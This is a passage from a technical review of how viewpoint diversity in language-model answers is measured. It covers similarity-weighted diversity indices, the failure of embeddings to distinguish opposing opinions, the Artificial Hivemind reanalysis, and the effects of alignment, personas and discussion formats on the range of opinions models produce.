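$$\sum_j Z_{ij}\,w_j = 1 \quad \text{for every } i$$

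If the matrix has only positive eigenvalues and all the weights are positive, the best mix is unique and includes every position, with shares proportional to the weights. For the three positions on the line, the weights are 1, 0 and 1, so the best mix leaves out the moderate position. For the two similar bans and "no ban", all the weights are positive, and the best mix has about 49 percent of the answers for "no ban" and about 26 percent for each ban, with a score of 1.86.

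When a moderate position is equally similar to both extremes, the condition reduces to a simple rule. If *s* is its similarity to each extreme and *t* is the similarity between the extremes, the best mix includes the moderate position only if:

$$s < \frac{1+t}{2}$$

On the line, *s* is 0.5 and *t* is 0, so the moderate position is exactly at the limit, and a small change in the similarities can bring it back into the best mix. Leinster and Cobbold suggest converting distances with the formula $e^{-ud}$, where *u* is a constant. If *u* is 1, *s* is 0.61 and *t* is 0.37, and the best mix gives the moderate view 16 percent of the answers. An even spread still scores no higher than the extremes alone, at about 1.46. The positions and distances are the same in both cases, so whether the moderate view belongs in the best mix depends on how distance is converted into similarity.

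Leinster and Meckes also identify cases in which the best mix includes every position. In one, every pair of positions has a similarity below 1/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of positions. That limit is 0.5 for three positions and 0.11 for ten. In another, the similarities come from a tree, as with species grouped into genera and families.

Researchers disagree about whether dropping a position is a fault. Leinster and Meckes argue that it can be reasonable. They imagine a forest with one oak species and ten pine species, all equally common, and then add an eleventh pine species. The forest is now even more dominated by pine, so its diversity should fall, and removing the eleventh pine species should raise it. They add that anyone who values every distinction between species should choose low similarities to reflect this.

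The forest example is a weaker defence than it seems, because the score falls only if all the species must stay equally common. If the pines are all equally similar to one another, the similarity matrix has the form of a tree, and the highest-scoring mix keeps every pine at a reduced share. But when the positions lie on a line, the highest-scoring mix leaves out the moderate position.

Mironov and Prokhorenkova take the opposite view. One of their requirements for a diversity measure, uniqueness, is that replacing a duplicate with something different always raises the score. The average distance fails this requirement, as *Challenges of Generating Structurally Diverse Graphs* (2024) also proves. For example, four answers split evenly between the extremes have an average distance of 0.67 over the six pairs, but replacing one of them with a moderate answer lowers the average to 0.58. Ohsaka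 (2023), in *A Critical Reexamination of Intra-List Distance and Dispersion*, found the same problem in recommendation systems, where choosing items to maximise the average distance can select near-duplicates.

For pluralism, whether the extremes should score higher depends on the purpose of the measurement. The higher score is correct if researchers want to know how far apart a model's answers are. It is a fault for Overton pluralism, because a resident who wants a weekday ban may reject both extremes, and hearing the case for each of them does not give the resident the case for a weekday ban. When positions lie on a line, Rao's measure is also highest when half of the answers are at each end, which is what people usually mean by a polarised debate.

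The Vendi score does better on this example at order 1. With similarity again defined as 1 minus distance, it gives 2.49 to the even spread and 2 to the extremes, because partial similarity counts for less. At order infinity, however, the extremes score higher (2 to 1.76), and *Geometric Kernel Diversity* describes points on a line for which the ordinary Vendi score also violates uniqueness.

The danger is greatest if a developer trains a model to maximise one of these scores. Maximising Rao's measure on this line would push the share of moderate answers towards zero while the reported diversity rose. Reporting the plain number of positions as well would reveal the loss, because that count would fall from 3 to 2.

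## Embedding similarity as a measure of shared opinion

Most papers that account for similarity measure it as the cosine similarity of embeddings. All answers to one question share a topic, and often much of their vocabulary. If embeddings mainly reflect topic and phrasing, answers that disagree will look nearly identical, and a similarity-weighted score will stay close to 1 however many positions they take.

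The earlier example of three equally common positions (a full ban on cars, a ban that exempts delivery vans, and no ban) shows the size of the effect. Its Leinster-Cobbold score of order 2 was 1.73 when only the two bans had a high similarity. If embeddings give every pair a similarity of 0.9, the average similarity is (3 × 1 + 6 × 0.9) / 9 = 0.933 and the score falls to 1/0.933, or about 1.07. The Vendi score of order 1 is 1.34, and the plain Hill number is 3. The first two scores are much too low for a set that contains both a ban and its rejection.

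More positions would barely help. If *n* equally common positions all have a similarity of *s* to one another, the order-2 score is:

$$\frac{1}{s + (1-s)/n}$$

This can never exceed 1/*s*. At a similarity of 0.9 the ceiling is 1.11, even for a model with a hundred positions.

### Opposite sentences with similar embeddings

In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026) used the embedding model SONAR to compare a 44-word sentence about grants with two altered versions. The original sentence says that additional funding "may be available". Changing this to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96, and changing it to "may not be available" gave 0.98. Because the contradiction scored higher than the rewording, any threshold that accepts the rewording as the same claim also accepts the contradiction.

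The same paper also contains a larger test. A language model rewrote passages of US federal regulations, either changing the wording slightly or contradicting or distorting the original. The researchers set the thresholds so that each detection method gave a verdict on half of the passages. A method that compared whole passages by cosine similarity missed 25 percent of the contradictions and distortions it judged. Methods that used the same embeddings to look at the change from one sentence to the next missed 1 to 7 percent. The embeddings therefore contained information about the altered meaning that the cosine similarity of whole passages mostly didn't reflect.

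*ArguAgent* (Kleiman, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports the same difficulty in education. It describes software that puts pupils who disagree into discussion groups, which requires sorting their written answers by position. In the paper's example, pupils respond to the claim that all objects change shape when they collide. The researchers first tried clustering the answers with text-embedding-3-small, a widely used OpenAI embedding model, but "Objects DO change shape" and "Objects DON'T change shape" had a high similarity. They switched to a language model that reads the answers and identifies two to four positions. The paper gives no similarity values, and researchers imitating pupils wrote the 200 test answers, so this is a report of practical experience more than a measurement.

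### Searching for arguments on one side

Searching for arguments on one side of a debate can show how often embeddings confuse the two sides. In *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026) wrote queries that combine an instruction, such as "Find arguments supporting", with a claim, then used an embedding model to retrieve the arguments closest to each query. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the best of the three models they tested, 39.7 percent of the retrieved arguments concerned the right claim but took the wrong side. A model that matched topics perfectly but ignored stance would make this error 50 percent of the time if every claim had equally many arguments for and against it.

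Sparacino and colleagues deleted single words from the queries to see which ones affected the model's similarity scores. Deleting a stance word such as "supporting" changed the similarity to wrong-side arguments by only 0.036 on average. They then trained the model on sets of three texts, each containing a query, an argument on the requested side and an argument about the same claim on the other side. The error rate fell to 2 percent, and the effect of deleting a stance word rose to 0.238.

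After training, the model more often retrieved arguments that took the requested stance but on the wrong claim, a side effect that Sparacino and colleagues call topical collapse. The share of such arguments rose from 5.6 to 12.9 percent on one test set. For another model, Instructor-XL, it rose from 7.5 to 22.6 percent. More varied training data reduced the problem in sufficiently powerful models.

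The trained models were too sensitive to words such as "supports" and "refutes". This could be a problem even for a response set, where topical collapse might seem harmless because every answer addresses the same question. A measure that relied on such words could merge a proposal to ban cars with a proposal to tax them, because both support something.

Reranking, which takes more computation, did not solve the problem either. Search systems often pass their results to a reranker, a model that reads the query together with each result, here an argument, and reorders the results. An off-the-shelf reranker lowered the original model's error rate only from 39.7 to 38.5 percent, and it raised the trained model's error rate from 2 to 35.3 percent.

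### Similarity and approval on deliberation platforms

Embeddings contain some information about opinion. On platforms such as Polis and Remesh, people write short statements about a public issue and vote on statements by others. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, sorted the statements each participant had voted on into five groups by cosine similarity to the participant's own text. With all four embedding models they tried, approval rose steadily from the least similar group to the most similar, by about 15 to 20 percentage points in total.

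There are two possible reasons. Nearby statements may express similar opinions, or people who share an opinion may simply use similar words. To separate the two, Blair and colleagues assume that some directions in the embedding space carry preference-relevant information, such as stance and values, and that the rest carry what they call nuisance, such as style and wording. Let *a* be a participant's own text, *p* a statement the participant prefers and *n* one the participant likes less. The difference in cosine similarity then splits into two parts:

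$$\cos(a,p) - \cos(a,n) = \Delta_S + \Delta_T$$

Here $\Delta_S$ comes from the preference directions and $\Delta_T$ from the nuisance directions. Cosine similarity adds them with equal weight, so it ranks the two statements correctly whenever the sum is positive, even if the whole advantage comes from shared wording.

Blair and colleagues therefore built cases in which similarity of opinion and similarity of wording conflict. They had GPT-4o rewrite participants' texts, once with the same opinion in new words and once with the opposite opinion in nearly the same words. In one example, the original text argues that something should be legal because religion has no place in politics. The reversed version changes "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place". Its similarity to the original is 0.87, compared with 0.82 for a differently worded defence of secular law.

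The table shows how often cosine similarity rated the correct statement as closer, before and after the researchers retrained each embedding model. Natural comparisons use real participants' ratings from 11 datasets, and hard comparisons are the 875 artificial conflicts. Random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

| Embedding model | Natural, before | Natural, after | Hard, before | Hard, after |
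|---|---|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% | 68.6% | 48.3% | 80.0% |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4% | 63.0% | 26.7% | 78.7% |
| BGE-large | 59.2% | 61.1% | 6.3% | 32.8% |
| all-mpnet-base | 57.8% | 58.6% | 8.2% | 27.4% |

Before retraining, BGE-large placed the text with the reversed opinion closer to the original than the text with the shared opinion in about 94 percent of the hard cases. Blair and colleagues conclude that the apparent preference signal in ordinary embeddings comes almost entirely from nuisance factors. That seems right for BGE-large and all-mpnet-base but too strong for sentence-T5-XL. The reversed text keeps most of the original's words, so if sentence-T5-XL's embeddings held almost no information about stance, the reversed text should be closer nearly every time. It was closer only about half the time.

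For retraining, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote opinions on a pool of 2,000 political and social issues, and GPT-4o rewrote them in the same two ways. The training minimised this loss, averaged over the examples:

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-(\cos(a,p)-\cos(a,n))}\right)$$

The loss is small when the text with the shared opinion is much closer to the original than the reversed text is. Blair and colleagues prove that if shared wording favours the wrong text on average, giving the nuisance part a weight of at least 0 but less than 1 produces a lower expected loss than ordinary cosine similarity. Training on such examples should therefore push the model to rely less on wording. The researchers stopped training before the model had fully fitted the artificial examples, because it might otherwise have learned to treat shared wording as a sign of disagreement.

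The gains on real votes are modest, at most 3.4 percentage points. Using votes on the topic itself helped more. For each dataset, Blair and colleagues left the original sentence-T5-XL embeddings unchanged and used some participants' votes to learn which 20 or so directions in them mattered for that topic. This raised accuracy to 77.6 percent on natural comparisons and, without training on any hard examples, to 81.1 percent on hard ones. With about 50 labelled comparisons, this method matched the generally retrained model.

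Correct rankings do not guarantee a useful diversity score, because the score depends on the similarity values. In the example about legality, the retrained model ranks the texts correctly, but the agreeing text's similarity to the original is 0.81 and the opposing text's is 0.79. A set containing the original and the opposing text would therefore have an order-2 Leinster-Cobbold score of 1.12, compared with 1.10 for a set containing the original and the agreeing text.

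The topic-specific embeddings separate the same texts clearly, with similarities of −0.74 for the opposing pair and 0.99 for the agreeing pair. But the formula expects similarities from 0 to 1, so the negative value would give the opposing pair a score of 7.7. Replacing the negative value with 0 gives scores of 2.00 for the opposing pair and 1.01 for the agreeing pair, which is what a measure of viewpoints should give. To use these embeddings, a researcher who samples answers from a language model would need to collect votes on them.

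People can also approve of two different positions. A resident may approve of both a car ban and a public vote on it, so embeddings trained on approval may place these positions close together. The hard comparisons don't test for this, because each wrong text states the reverse of the original opinion.

### What experts judged in the 87 percent result

*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger support for embeddings. Five experts made pairwise comparisons of diversity. The Vendi score matched their judgments in 87 percent of cases, the average cosine distance between texts in 81 percent, and distance from the group's average embedding in 82 percent.

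The texts were scientific research proposals that groups of language-model agents wrote after a discussion. Different proposals usually need different words, as do the hypotheses in the study by Nguyen and colleagues, so the result supports the Vendi score as a measure of varied ideas. It does not show that the score can separate opinions, because the experts did not judge whether the proposals disagreed.

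### The Artificial Hivemind claim

The most prominent claim that language models all produce the same ideas also relies on embeddings. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots, such as requests to brainstorm, and sampled many answers to a subset of them. They compared the answers with text-embedding-3-small, the embedding model that failed in the classroom project.

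In 79 percent of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Different models' answers to the same request were almost as similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair of models. For comparison, answers to different requests mostly had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2. Jiang and colleagues called the pattern an "Artificial Hivemind" and warned that repeated exposure to such text could make people think more alike.

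The best-known example in "Artificial Hivemind" is a request for a metaphor about time. The paper plots the embeddings of 50 answers from each of 25 models in two dimensions and reports two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver.

Jiang and colleagues also tested min-p sampling, a way of choosing tokens designed to increase variety. With min-p, 81 percent of pairs still had a similarity above 0.7, and 61.2 percent were above 0.8. They concluded that model developers needed to address the problem in training.

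### The reanalysis of 2026

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that a high similarity means little without a suitable comparison. Almost any two sensible answers to the same request, whether people or models wrote them, will be more alike than an answer about a fictional religion and one about extra oxygen in the air, which share no topic, vocabulary or format.

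In answers shared by Jiang and colleagues, the researchers looked for pairs that respond to the same request with different ideas. The language model Claude Fable 5 read 100 answers to each of 15 requests and labeled each answer with one core idea. The researchers also clustered the embeddings of answers to 50 requests and compared answers from different clusters. The labels are the more independent check, because the clusters come from the same embeddings as the similarities.

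| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | not given | 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas by label | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same request, different clusters | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same request, all pairs with min-p (Jiang and colleagues) | above 0.8 | 81% | 61.2% |

Pairs of answers with different ideas typically have a similarity of about 0.7, and between a fifth and a third of them exceed 0.8. A score that used these similarities directly would have a very low maximum. If every pair of different ideas had a similarity of 0.7, the order-2 Leinster-Cobbold score could never exceed 1.43, however many ideas there were.

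Some convergence remains after this correction. The pairs in the original study pass the 0.8 threshold about two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. If 20 to 32 percent of pairs with different ideas pass, at least 43 to 52 percent of the study's pairs must share an idea to produce its overall rate of 61.2 percent, even if every pair with a shared idea passes. This is a rough estimate, because the two sets of pairs come from different mixes of models and requests. Still, it suggests that the original baseline made a real effect look larger than it is.

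The new baseline may be too high because it consists of model-written answers, and a style common to all models could make even different ideas look similar. When the requests differ, two answers from one model are hardly more similar than answers from two models (0.111 compared with 0.109), so style alone adds almost nothing to the similarity in that case. Style could still matter among answers to the same request, but only a comparison with human writing could show whether it does.

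### Counting metaphors instead of clusters

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the claim about rivers and weavers without using embeddings. They asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, 50 times each, and Claude Fable 5 recorded what each of the 750 answers compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of the answers, a sculptor in 18.4 percent, a pickpocket in 16.4 percent and a weaver in only 13.6 percent. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because some answers offered several metaphors.

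The effective number of metaphors, calculated as a Hill number of order 1, was 6.23 across all the metaphors the models mentioned. But 132 answers, most of them from five of the models, listed several options instead of giving one. Among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, 85.1 percent used the river, and the effective number was 1.86. This lower number describes the variety users get from answers that give one metaphor.

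The answers from the original study were even more concentrated. Of 2,150 answers from 43 models, 90.2 percent used the river and only 3.3 percent used weaving, the second cluster that Jiang and colleagues named. Schaeffer and colleagues describe the pattern as one dominant metaphor followed by many rare ones. This corrects the description of two clusters, but the models still don't look diverse. Time was also a favourable example for the original claim, because answers from the same model varied less on time than on any of the other eleven topics in the reanalysis.

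Embedding clusters would have been a poor substitute for these labels, because three clustering methods found 4, 5 and 42 clusters in the same 2,150 answers. The original two-dimensional plot was no more reliable, since such plots captured only 25 to 41 percent of the variation in the newer models' embeddings, depending on the topic and the embedding model.

Average similarity also doesn't show whether a set of answers consists of mild rephrasings of one metaphor or has one dominant metaphor and several rare ones, because both sets could have the same average. In the new sample, answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805 across the twelve topics, close to the original result.

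### When embedding diversity rises and ideas do not

Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute the conclusion that developers need to change how they train models. The failure of one sampling method, min-p, does not show that others would fail, and they interpret the human ratings that min-p's developers collected as showing that it does not increase diversity. They tried rewording the request instead, for example by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery.

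Their results show that embedding diversity can rise much more than the number of ideas. One of their measures, effective rank, is closely related to the Vendi score. With the poet instruction, the effective rank of all the models' answers together rose from 43.7 to 120.2, averaged over the twelve topics. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, a change that could easily be due to chance.

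The prompt may have changed the ideas as well as the wording. Among the answers that the labelling model could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent under the strongest rewordings. But the share it could not classify roughly doubled, from 20 percent to between 39 and 45 percent, which makes both results uncertain. Judged by effective rank alone, the models' range would have appeared to nearly triple.

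In October 2026, Jiang and colleagues revised their paper to describe two visually prominent regions in the plot, acknowledge that answers to different requests are not a matched baseline, and present training as one part of the remedy. The size of the effect is still disputed. The dispute is also more about ideas than viewpoints, because calling time a river does not contradict calling it a thief.

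### Choosing a baseline

The claim that models could narrow human expression requires a comparison with people, which neither side of the dispute has. People have long used the river as a metaphor for time, so its popularity among models could reflect either a lack of variety in their output or how often people use it. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three requests through a crowdsourcing service, but did not use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

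Studies that include human writing support part of the original claim. Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, compared stories by ten language models with stories people had posted on Reddit in response to writing prompts. Human judges and three automatic methods assessed narrative similarity, and the models' stories were consistently more alike than the human ones. Kim and colleagues found a similar gap in the main arguments of opinion essays. Both studies compared something more specific than overall embedding similarity, which matters because models can converge in one respect and differ in another. Hu, Underwood and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, report that models' outputs are similar in meaning but differ in form, which embedding similarity hides.

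A human baseline shows whether models are narrower than people, but not what a similarity of 0.8 means for a given question. Interpreting that score requires pairs of answers to the same question that people have already judged. For the car question, a researcher could collect some pairs that take the same position in different words and some that take different positions in similar words, then calculate each pair's similarity with the study's embedding model. If the two groups' scores barely overlap, a threshold between them is reasonable.

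A similarity-weighted score needs rescaled values instead of a threshold. If *b* is the typical similarity of answers with unrelated positions, one simple choice is:

$$s' = \max\left(0,\ \frac{s-b}{1-b}\right)$$

Suppose *b* is 0.90 for the three positions on cars and the two bans have a similarity of 0.95. After rescaling, the bans have a similarity of 0.5, the other pairs have 0, and the order-2 score is 2.25. Without rescaling, the score would be 1.06. The result depends heavily on *b*, so a report should give its value.

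Rescaling the similarity scores cannot correct a wrong ranking. In the example about grants, the contradiction scored 0.98 and the rewording 0.96, so any formula that rises with similarity will still rate the contradiction as closer to the original answer. A researcher who finds many such reversals among the judged pairs needs a different method, such as topic-specific embeddings trained on votes, a test for contradiction, or direct labels of each answer's position.

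## Diversity within one answer, across answers and across models

Even when every answer is labelled correctly, a single diversity score may not show where the variety is. Suppose two models answer the car question, and half of their combined answers favour the ban while half oppose it. The effective number of positions is 2 whether one model always favours the ban and the other always opposes it, or each model takes both sides equally often. In the first case, people who use only one of the models never see the opposite position, however many times they ask.

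Ecologists have terms for these levels. When they survey several forest plots, alpha diversity is the average diversity within a plot, gamma diversity is the diversity of all the plots pooled, and beta diversity is how much the plots differ from one another. For language models, the equivalent of a plot can be a model or a single answer, since one answer may present several positions.

| Arrangement | Within one answer | Across one model's answers | Across models | Total |
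|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each model always takes its own side | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Each model takes each side in half of its answers | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Every answer presents both sides | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In each row, the total is the product of the other three numbers. Someone who asks one model once sees both positions only in the last arrangement, but someone who asks it many times will also see both in the second.

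### Adding or multiplying

In the table, gamma is alpha times beta, so beta is gamma divided by alpha. Some ecologists add alpha and beta instead, so that beta is gamma minus alpha, and ecologists have argued for decades over which method to use.

Additive beta is the number of positions that the average model lacks. For two models that always take opposite sides, it is 2 − 1 = 1. It is also 1 for two nearly identical models that each have ten equally common positions and share nine of them, because together they have 11 positions and 11 − 10 = 1. Multiplicative beta, computed from the same counts, is 2 for the opposed models and 1.1 for the similar ones.

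Multiplication suits effective numbers because of their doubling property. Multiplicative beta equals 2 for any two equally diverse models that share no positions, whether each has one position or fifty. Beta is therefore the effective number of completely different models.

Addition is correct for raw entropy, and the two methods agree once entropy is converted:

$$H_\gamma = H_\alpha + H_\beta \quad\Rightarrow\quad 2^{H_\gamma} = 2^{H_\alpha} \times 2^{H_\beta}$$

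If one model favours the ban in 90 percent of its answers and the other opposes it in 90 percent, each has a viewpoint entropy of 0.47 bits. The pooled answers have 1 bit, and the difference between the models accounts for the remaining 0.53 bits. As effective numbers, alpha (within each model) is 1.38, beta (between models) is 1.45 and gamma (pooled) is 2.

### When one answer presents both sides

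Many studies report that a model's answers become more alike after alignment, the training that turns a base model into an assistant. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) asked whether alignment removes views or combines them in a single answer.

The study used two sets of questions. One has 434 short yes-or-no questions on controversial topics, such as "Is Pluto a planet?". The other has 50 open questions from online forums and earlier research, mostly requests for advice or suggestions. The study mainly compared the base version of Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, with its aligned version, Llama 2 Chat. Each model answered every question five times at a temperature of 0.5.

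To measure similarity, Lake and colleagues reduced each answer to its set of word stems, leaving out common words such as "the". They then divided the number of stems that two answers share by the number that appear in either, and averaged this over all pairs. The average rose from 0.17 for the base model to 0.36 for the chat model on the controversial questions, and from 0.11 to 0.34 on the open questions.

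Part of this increase probably comes from length, because the chat model's answers to the controversial questions averaged 412 words and the base model's averaged 37. If a source picks words at random from a vocabulary of 1,000, two texts of 37 words have a similarity of about 0.02 and two texts of 412 words about 0.20. Length can't explain the whole increase, because GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers were the most alike, at 0.45, but averaged only 98 words.

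GPT-4 then labelled the stance of each answer to the controversial questions as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". Most of the base model's answers were "yes" or "no", while most of the chat model's were "both". Lake and colleagues also calculated the entropy of the five labels given to each question's answers, which was generally lower for the chat model.

The entropy of the labels can fall without any loss of views. Suppose the base model answers yes three times and no twice, and the chat model presents both sides all five times. The entropy falls from 0.97 bits to 0, because "both" counts as one category. But the average number of positions in an answer rises from 1 to 2, and the effective number of positions across all five answers rises slightly, from 1.96 to 2. Lake and colleagues describe the change as a loss of distributional pluralism and a gain in Overton pluralism, using the terms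 of Sorensen and colleagues.

Response entropy, the uncertainty about a model's exact text, has the same problem, though Lake and colleagues did not calculate it. Entropy can fall because a model has dropped a position or because it now puts every position into every answer. Researchers can tell these cases apart only by counting the positions in each answer.

Lake and colleagues also checked whether the chat model had lost useful content. For the open questions, GPT-4 rated how fully a chat answer covered the information in each of five base answers, and how helpful each base answer was. Chat answers usually covered the helpful base answers well, and the base answers they covered poorly were usually unhelpful. This suggests that alignment mostly filters and combines what the base model would say. However, the result depends on GPT-4's standard of helpfulness. If GPT-4 rates a blunt defence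 of one side as unhelpful, this test doesn't count losing that defence as a loss of useful content.

The researchers also tried to get the base model to write like the chat model without further training, by giving it worked examples and a short summary of the chat model's answer. On the open questions, the closest of five attempts had an average similarity of 0.33 to the chat model's answer, almost the same as the 0.34 between the chat model's own answers. On the controversial questions, the figures were 0.31 and 0.36. This shows only that the base model can write such answers with a lot of help, because the summary contains much of the content and the comparison is between a best attempt and an average.

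Yes-or-no questions are a weak test of how many views survive alignment. In Set B, GPT-4 might have labelled answers that propose a tax or a vote "other", along with off-topic answers. If alignment removed those proposals and left a balanced discussion of the ban, the change would count as a gain in pluralism under this scheme. The label "both" also requires only some information from each side, so an answer that mentions an objection only to dismiss it could count the same as an even-handed one.

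The open models in the study had at most 7 billion parameters and were already old when the final version appeared in 2025. Lake and colleagues warn that larger models may behave differently, and that their comparison cannot detect views missing from the base model.

### Roles and longer personas

*More Is Not More* counts separate opinions instead of labelling whole answers. Its factorial experiment independently varies what the prompt tells the model about who it is and how the model produces its answers. Seven chat models, each from a different company, answered 100 opinion questions that people had asked chatbots, such as what is wrong with capitalism.

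The description of the speaker had five levels of detail. The first called the model only "a helpful assistant". The second gave it an occupation in one sentence, such as an elementary school teacher. The third added a name, age, race, gender and location, the fourth a profile of about 60 words with details such as income and religion, and the fifth a life story of about 150 words. The four higher levels all described the same 20 invented people.

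The study mainly measured the average cosine distance between the embeddings of the extracted opinions, and it also counted clusters of similar opinions. Because prompts with a persona yielded fewer opinions, it also used rarefaction, which reduces samples to the same size before comparing them. The table of DeepSeek's results with one answer per call shows why this was necessary.

| Description of the speaker | Opinions per question | Clusters | Clusters at equal sample size | Average distance |
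|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 328 | 114 | 60 | 0.60 |
| Occupation | 152 | 107 | 80 | 0.67 |
| Plus name, age, race, gender, location | 160 | 112 | 85 | 0.68 |
| Plus 60-word profile | 153 | 106 | 80 | 0.68 |
| Plus 150-word life story | 188 | 139 | 96 | 0.70 |

Adding an occupation increased the number of clusters by a third at equal sample sizes, although the raw count was slightly lower.

The occupation raised the average distance in all seven models, by between 0.03 and 0.08. Adding a name and demographic details raised it in two models, lowered it in three and made no clear difference in the other two. The 60-word profile changed it by only 0.004 on average. The life story produced a higher average distance than the profile in every model, but in GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi the distance was still slightly lower than with the occupation alone.

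People judged some of these comparisons without knowing which prompt had produced which answer. In 84 judgements, they picked the answer from the occupation-only prompt as broader in viewpoint 38 percent of the time and the answer from the prompt with added demographic details 29 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. They also picked the occupation-only answer more often than the life-story answer, by 44 to 27 percent. That difference is not clear either, but it is in the opposite direction to the embedding result for most models. One explanation is that embeddings respond to biographical detail, which the judges were told to ignore.

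These judgements concern the range of views within a single answer, whereas the average distance covers the opinions of all 20 people. A persona could make each answer narrower and still make the whole set broader. Nobody judged answers with an occupation against answers with no persona, so the only evidence for the study's largest effect comes from embeddings.

The clusters are also much narrower than positions. The extraction prompt asks for causal claims as well as judgements, so several reasons for one policy count as separate opinions. The number of clusters also depends on the similarity threshold. Without a persona, DeepSeek's answers form 114 clusters per question at a threshold of 0.65, 61 at 0.55 and 183 at 0.75. The results are safer to read as evidence about the variety of arguments than about the variety of positions.

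### Temperature and instructions

Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 increased the average distance by at most 0.004 in the five models tested. Telling the model to consider diverse perspectives increased it by at most 0.015. A set of five personality descriptions, such as "creative" or "skeptical", increased it more, but on average only about 37 percent as much as occupations did. The temperature result fits the earlier finding on book reviews, though 0.7 to 1.0 is a narrow range.

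### Interviews and group discussions

The experiment compared three formats. In the simplest, each persona answered once. In the interview format, each persona answered and was then asked twice what else it thought. In the discussion format, five personas took turns for three rounds and could read what the others had written. With the same five life stories, interviews raised the average distance by 0.053 over single answers, and discussions by 0.042.

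Personas added less variety when they could read one another's responses. At equal sample sizes, giving the model a life story instead of no persona increased the number of clusters by 82 percent in interviews, 46 percent in single answers and 15 percent in discussions. The interview figure is probably too high, because the opinions came from five conversations without personas and 20 with them. Comparing equal numbers of opinions does not correct for this, since opinions from the same conversation are not independent.

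To find out whether two formats produce different opinions, the study defines an additive beta measure from the Vendi score:

$$\beta = \text{VS}(A \cup B) - w_A\,\text{VS}(A) - w_B\,\text{VS}(B)$$

Here *A* and *B* are the two sets of opinions, and the weights are their shares of all the opinions. Like other additive measures, beta depends on how diverse each set is. Two wholly different sets have a beta of 5 if each scores 5, and a beta of 30 if each scores 30. A second measure, the unique cluster ratio, is the share of one set's clusters that have no close match in the other set.

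Both measures are above zero even for two samples from the same source, because each sample contains some rare opinions that the other misses. The study therefore split DeepSeek's opinions without a persona into random halves. Beta between the halves was 4.0, and 29 percent of clusters had no match. Between temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, beta was 3.3 and 25 percent of clusters had no match, so the higher temperature did not produce a new range of opinions.

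When interviews and discussions used the same five life stories, 79 percent of opinion clusters had no match in the other format. After subtracting the baseline, the study concludes that about half of the clusters in each format do not appear in the other, and it recommends combining formats.

That estimate is probably too high. The baseline came from halves of about 164 opinions each, with no personas and less variety, and both differences make matches easier to find. In another comparison from the same study, an average of 76 percent of the clusters from single answers had no match in the interviews, although each interview began with the same question to the same persona. Much of the 79 percent may therefore be sampling noise. Running one format twice with the same personas would give a fairer baseline.

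The same caution applies to the finding that adding personas matters more than lengthening them. When the study divided the 20 life stories into random groups of five, 59 to 82 percent of the clusters in one group had no match in another, depending on the model. But each group supplied only about 40 to 65 opinions per question.

The comparison without personas gives better evidence that the format matters, because the samples are larger. In that comparison, 39 percent of single-answer clusters had no match in the interviews, not far above the baseline, while 62 percent of interview clusters had no match in the single answers. The follow-up questions therefore seem to have drawn out opinions that did not appear in repeated single answers.

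A further test changed the instructions for the last two rounds of the discussion. As expected, asking for agreement lowered the average distance, from 0.72 with neutral instructions to 0.69. Asking for disagreement produced two thirds more opinions but left the average distance at 0.72. One possible reason is that rebuttals stay on the same narrow topics. Another is that the embedding model, text-embedding-3-small, places a claim and its denial close together, so the measure misses the disagreement.

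### Sixteen models and 1.69 voices

If different models take different positions, using several of them should widen the range of positions people see. Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices*, using 15 invented cases from psychotherapy, where experts can reasonably disagree. Sixteen models from ten developers each interpreted every case 30 times. They had to choose from a list of ten therapeutic frameworks, such as cognitive-behavioural or psychodynamic, and write 600 to 800 words in a fixed format.

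For each run, the researchers calculated the Vendi score of the embeddings of 16 texts, one from each model. The score averaged 1.69 and never exceeded 1.91, out of a possible 16. For comparison, 16 texts on the same case from a single model averaged 1.43.

The ratio of these scores is a rough multiplicative beta of 1.18, where 1 would mean that using different models made no difference. The true value is probably somewhat higher, because the prompts for the single-model texts listed the frameworks in different orders, which adds variation. Within each mixed set, the prompts all used the same order.

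The models could have taken two or more positions and still received this score. As in the Artificial Hivemind dispute, the similarities need a baseline, because the texts discussed the same case in the same format. The average similarity between models was about 0.90. If even unrelated interpretations of a case have a similarity of 0.90, sixteen models with sixteen different interpretations would score only 1.76.

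The choice of framework is the closest thing in this study to a position. On average, about 69 percent of the models in a run chose the most popular framework. If all the others had chosen the same second framework, the effective number of frameworks at order 1 would have been 1.86, and it would have been higher if they had spread over several. Yet the Vendi score varied little with agreement on a framework, averaging 1.70 in the quarter of runs with the least agreement and 1.64 in the quarter with the most. Vega-Barbas and colleagues conclude that the fixed list of frameworks does not explain why the texts were so alike. The small difference could also mean that the embeddings depend very little on which framework a text uses.

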